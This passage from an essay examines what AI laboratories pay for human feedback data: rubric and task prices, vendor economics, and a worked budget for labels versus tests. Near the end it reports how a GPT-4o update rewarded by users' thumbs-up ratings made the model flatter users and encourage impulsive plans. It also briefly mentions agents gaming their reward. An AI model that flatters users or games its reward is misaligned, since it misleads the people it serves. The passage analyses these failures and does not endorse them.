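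Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, reached a much larger figure by estimating what it would cost to pay people to write the text from which 64 language models learned. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute without stopping to think, for $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. The text would still have cost at least ten times as much as training for every model, and 300 times as much for GPT-4. This estimate supports an argument about what developers owe writers. It doesn't show whether another paid label is worth buying, because most of the text isn't human feedback and developers got nearly all of it for free.

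### From comparisons to tasks

Laboratories no longer buy mainly what made the early vendors rich. Chirag Mahapatra, a Mercor vice-president, told Huang and Wang how the work had changed. Early crowdworkers sorted spam and marked stop signs in photographs, and later workers picked the best of several chatbot answers for RLHF. Mercor now recruits people with doctorates and mathematics olympiad medals to write solutions and grading criteria. Vendors that used to sell labels, including Mercor and Surge, now also sell RL environments. In 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, which had spent two years recreating business software for agents to practise on.

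The new products cost far more per item. Recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Workers quoted in *Feeding the machine* say a rubric often takes ten hours or more. The table combines these figures with prices from Barber and Denain and from Huang and Wang. For rubrics, it assumes that the expert earns $50 to $400 an hour and that the vendor keeps a third of what the laboratory pays.

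| What the laboratory buys | Approximate price |
|---|---|
| One record of how a user worked through a task | $150 to $440 |
| One RL task with its grader | $200 to $2,000 |
| One rubric that takes ten hours | $750 to $6,000 |
| A working copy of a simple website | $20,000 |
| A detailed copy of a product such as Slack | $300,000 |

People in the data industry told The Verge that laboratories order tens or hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training run. At the lowest price in the table, 100,000 rubrics would cost $75 million.

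Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* describes one such project from the worker's side. A mathematician writes a problem and its answer, then tries the problem on a model. If the model solves it quickly, the platform considers it too easy and pays nothing. If not, other mathematicians must approve both the problem and the answer. The advertised pay is $50 an hour, but half the assigned tasks are reviewing others' problems, which pays $25 an hour. A mathematician who splits their time equally between writing and reviewing, and spends half their writing hours on problems the platform doesn't accept, would average $25 an hour.

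These rules also show why the price of a useful problem rises as models improve. Suppose each problem takes an hour to write. If the model can solve half of them, a mathematician needs two hours on average to produce one it can't solve. If it can solve 90%, they need ten. The platform can shift some of this cost to mathematicians by not paying for the hours spent on problems the model solves, but they will eventually stop accepting that. The laboratory will then have to pay more for each problem, even though one that takes ten hours to produce doesn't necessarily teach the agent more than one that used to take two.

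Laboratories still buy the older products. Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, told The Verge that demand for every type of data keeps increasing and that the newer types are "almost complementary" to the older ones. Chen has an interest in saying so because he sells both, but Anthropic says it still engages workers for preference selection, which supports the first part of his claim. The decline of Appen, an Australian company built on crowdsourced labels, is evidence against it. Appen's market value fell from $4.3 billion in August 2020 to less than $130 million by late 2025. But five customers had supplied 80% of its revenue, so it could have collapsed simply because they switched to better vendors.

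### Whether rising spending shows that human feedback still pays

Kang, one of the two researchers behind the comparison with computing, told The Verge that if the laboratories' hopes for general intelligence were right, their need for human data would fall as performance rose. Instead they are spending more than ever. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, makes the same point as Mercor's chief executive, writing that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve. Foody was announcing that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, so investors evidently believe it. (Mercor itself spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries.)

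Laboratories' spending on experts is some evidence that expert time is valuable, since a laboratory that could buy computing or AI labels instead presumably expects expert time to be worth the price. But revenue is price multiplied by quantity, and neither is the marginal value in the break-even condition. For example, Mercor's $410 million in contractor pay could have bought about eight million hours at $50 an hour or one million at $400.

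Total spending can also rise while most kinds of human feedback stop being worth buying. Suppose a laboratory buys five million comparisons at $2 each one year, for $10 million. The next year, comparisons are worthless to it, so it instead buys 20,000 tasks at $1,000 each, for $20 million. Its spending on people has doubled, although it buys 99.6% fewer items.

Some of the growth at individual vendors is business taken from others. After Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, rival laboratories left Scale because they no longer trusted it to be neutral, and demand for Handshake's services tripled overnight. Vendors can also lose revenue when laboratories hire their own experts, even if the laboratories need no less human feedback. A founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories were doing "substantially more in-housing".

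Laboratories also spend money to stay ahead of rivals. Barber and Denain report that a laboratory pays four to five times as much for an environment that the vendor agrees not to sell to anyone else. If a laboratory pays $5,000 for an exclusive task that it could have had for $1,000, the extra $4,000 is for keeping the task from its rivals. That can be good business, but the agent learns the same things whether or not a rival has the task. The advantage may also be short-lived. After hackers stole data from Mercor, ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* described specialised data as a rapidly vanishing American asset.

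Many purchases may also be one-off. A laboratory keeps the datasets it buys, so a vendor can seldom sell it the same one twice. Huang and Wang explain that once a supplier has delivered data on one branch of law, the next order is for a different branch, and that a laboratory can itself rework 100,000 purchased items into 300,000. Longreads quotes an article by the journalist Josh Dzieza that makes the same point about workers, whose jobs last only until machines can imitate them. If this explanation is right, spending grows while laboratories are entering new fields and falls when they run out of them. Mercor estimates that frontier laboratories have met only 2% to 5% of their data needs, which would put that fall far in the future, but Mercor has an obvious interest in a low estimate.

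The last rival explanation is that human data is cheap compared with computing. A laboratory that spends $19 billion on computing and $1 billion on human data recovers the cost of the data if it makes the computing just over 5% more productive. A difference that small is hard to measure, so the laboratory could overspend for years without noticing.

*Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, published by Mechanize, a company that sells such tasks, argues that this is a reason to pay more for them. Suppose an agent makes 64 attempts at a task, and each attempt uses 500,000 tokens (pieces of text) at $15 per million. One training run then costs $480 per task, and five runs cost $2,400. If a $200 task is bad, most of the money spent on running it is wasted. The logic is sound, but the total depends on the number of attempts. Mechanize attributes the figure of 64 to DeepSeek-R1, whereas DeepSeek's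 description of R1-Zero gives 16 attempts per question, which would lower the total to $600. If laboratories keep data and computing in proportion, their spending on people will rise whenever their computing budgets do, even if each task is no more useful than before.

These explanations predict different things:

- If human feedback has a high marginal value, laboratories should go on buying it in fields where their agents already do well.
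- If purchases are one-off, orders in each field should peak and then fall.
- If competition drives spending, laboratories should mostly buy exclusive data, and lose interest in data that their rivals also have.
- If the small share of cost explains it, spending on people should follow the computing budget rather than the results of tests.

A little evidence supports the second prediction. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought demand for mathematics tasks "might be shrinking", and another said that such tasks don't transfer well to other skills. Mathematics is also where automatic checks work best. Researchers may stop using an individual task once the agent solves it about 70% of the time, so a laboratory will need a steady supply of harder tasks even in fields where it keeps buying them.

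A more direct test is an ablation, in which a laboratory trains one model with a dataset and another without it, keeping the rest of the training the same. The difference in results is the marginal value of the whole dataset. Huang and Wang report that Chinese model developers have begun to calculate the return on their purchases and run ablations, and that they blacklist suppliers whose data turns out to be a mess. One team keeps a "tree" of more than 20 basic abilities and 80 to 90 kinds of work, adds data for one branch at a time and checks whether that ability improves. This shows that buyers no longer take the value of human data for granted, but they keep the results private, so we don't know what they found.

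Vendors publish the favourable cases, such as Mercor's training of a large open model, Qwen3.5, on 1,928 tasks written by specialists. EconoTimes reports that the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt on a separate 480-task benchmark rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. At $200 to $2,000 each, the training tasks would have cost between $390,000 and $3.9 million, or about $34,000 to $345,000 for each percentage point. The gain is too large to be chance, but the cost per point is an average over all 1,928 tasks, so it doesn't show how much another thousand would add. Mercor also reports no comparison with tasks written by AI.

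### What each view tells a laboratory to buy

The three views give different advice, and the differences depend on the kind of work.

| Type of work | If agents outgrow human feedback | If human data is mainly an anchor | If people stay necessary and set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable, such as code and mathematics | Computing, and tests until agents can learn from real results | A few thousand readable human examples, then computing | Harder tasks, and engineers to find and repair faulty tests |
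| Expert but hard to check, such as treatment plans | Records of outcomes, with expert opinions only until results arrive | A sample of how practitioners work in each field | Rubrics, and experts who check the agent's work with AI critics |
| Taste and values | Reports from users, most of them unpaid | A small sample from each group, renewed as habits change | Direct questions to the people affected, and written principles |
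| Evaluation | Measured outcomes, and checks that the agent isn't gaming its reward | Comparisons with human behaviour the agent hasn't seen | Gold labels and adversarial testing, in growing amounts |

None of the views supports buying more ordinary comparisons for code or mathematics. They differ most on expert work that is hard to check, which is also where vendors advertise their lawyers and doctors. Laboratories buy rubrics in these fields, which fits the view that people set the pace. It is also compatible with the view that agents will outgrow human feedback, because a laboratory may be buying opinions only until it can measure outcomes. If laboratories obtained good outcome data for some branch of medicine, continuing to buy rubrics for it would favor the first view, and stopping would favor the second.

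If human data is mainly an anchor, a laboratory should need a limited amount for each field. One training team told Huang and Wang that 10,000 to 100,000 good examples are enough to train a model to a fairly high standard in a specialised field. If each example were a task costing $200 to $2,000, one field would cost $2 million to $200 million. Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States. Covering each one separately would cost roughly $1.6 billion to $160 billion, which could be a minor expense or more than Depue's forecast for the whole industry. The cost would be much lower if skills transfer between occupations, as they do between coding and mathematics.

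### One budget worked out

Suppose a laboratory has $100,000 to improve an office agent, and an AI labeller has already compared many pairs of the agent's answers. The labeller mislabels 5% of ordinary pairs and half of a group of 2,000 doubtful pairs, which the laboratory can identify. Assume for now that human experts are always right, so a human label helps whenever it contradicts the AI's.

The laboratory can buy general labels on random pairs, targeted labels on doubtful ones, or tests that grade the agent's work automatically. A targeted label costs twice as much as a general one because doubtful pairs are harder to judge. A test costs $1,000 to write and $600 in computing over its life. We assume that a test improves the agent as much as correcting ten labels would.

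| Purchase | Cost each | Corrections each | Cost per correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| General label | $10 | 0.05 | $200 |
| Targeted label | $20 | 0.5 | $40 |
| Test | $1,600 | Equivalent to 10 | $160 |

The laboratory should first spend $40,000 on labels for all 2,000 doubtful pairs, which gives 1,000 corrections. It should also spend about $5,000 on 500 general labels. These correct only about 25 mistakes, but they can reveal a kind of mistake that the AI labeller makes with confidence. If such a mistake affects 1% of pairs, the sample has a 99% chance of including at least one. The remaining $55,000 pays for 34 tests, which give another 340 corrections. The total is about 1,365 corrections, compared with 500 if the laboratory had spent everything on general labels.

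The split depends on how many corrections a test is worth and on the cost of computing. If a test is worth fewer than eight corrections, general labels are a better purchase, and the laboratory should spend the $55,000 on those instead. If it is worth more than 40, tests are better than even targeted labels, and the laboratory should buy as many useful tests as it can before paying for any labels. At Mechanize's figure of $2,400 per task for computing, a test costs $3,400 in all and has to be worth at least 17 corrections to beat general labels, so the laboratory shouldn't buy any tests if each is worth ten.

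The experts' accuracy matters even more. On a doubtful pair, the AI's label is right half the time, so a label from an expert who is right 90% of the time adds 0.4 corrections on average, and each correction costs $50. If the experts are right only 62.5% of the time, each correction costs $160, the same as a correction from tests. If they are less accurate than that, the laboratory should buy tests first. At 50% accuracy the targeted labels add nothing, and below 50% they make the agent worse.

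In this example, general labels lose their value for training much sooner as the AI labeller improves. The AI already labels 95% of ordinary pairs correctly, so an expert who makes one mistake in 20 adds as many errors as they remove. Targeted labels lose that value later, when the agent's work becomes too hard for experts to judge, and tests stay useful until the agent can pass them reliably. A laboratory could estimate all these numbers with a few hundred double-checked labels and one ablation, which would cost far less than buying the wrong thing.

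### Feedback that users give for free

A laboratory with a popular product can also collect feedback without paying for it. Users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, rewrite an answer or report that a program still doesn't work. Data from other companies' users can be valuable too. The Verge notes that users of Cursor's coding tool produce the kind that laboratories pay for. Huang and Wang describe the founder of a profitable app company who asked a friend at DeepSeek about technical trends, and the friend advised giving up the product and selling its data.

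Much of this isn't human feedback in the sense used here, because a user who accepts an edit is only trying to finish some work. A thumbs-up is deliberate and costs the laboratory almost nothing. Under the break-even condition, the laboratory should use it whenever it helps at all, but its marginal value can be negative.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In May, it explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said this reward, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

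Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer one point higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer two points higher. If the ratings have a weight of w and the main reward a weight of 1 − w, the combined reward favors flattery when 2w is greater than 1 − w, which happens when w exceeds one third. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because they would only measure more precisely how much users like to be flattered.

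Paid labellers like flattery too, but a laboratory can tell them what to look for, give them time to check the facts and ask them about conversations in which they have no personal stake. Free ratings come from whoever chooses to press the button, usually just after reading an answer and before acting on it. They are most useful for questions on which the user is the authority, such as whether a reply was too long, and least useful when the user asked because they didn't know the answer.

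Before the release, OpenAI's automatic test results looked good, and the many users who tried the new version in a controlled comparison seemed to like it. A few expert testers, whom OpenAI had paid to look for problems, said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' ratings and released the update anyway.
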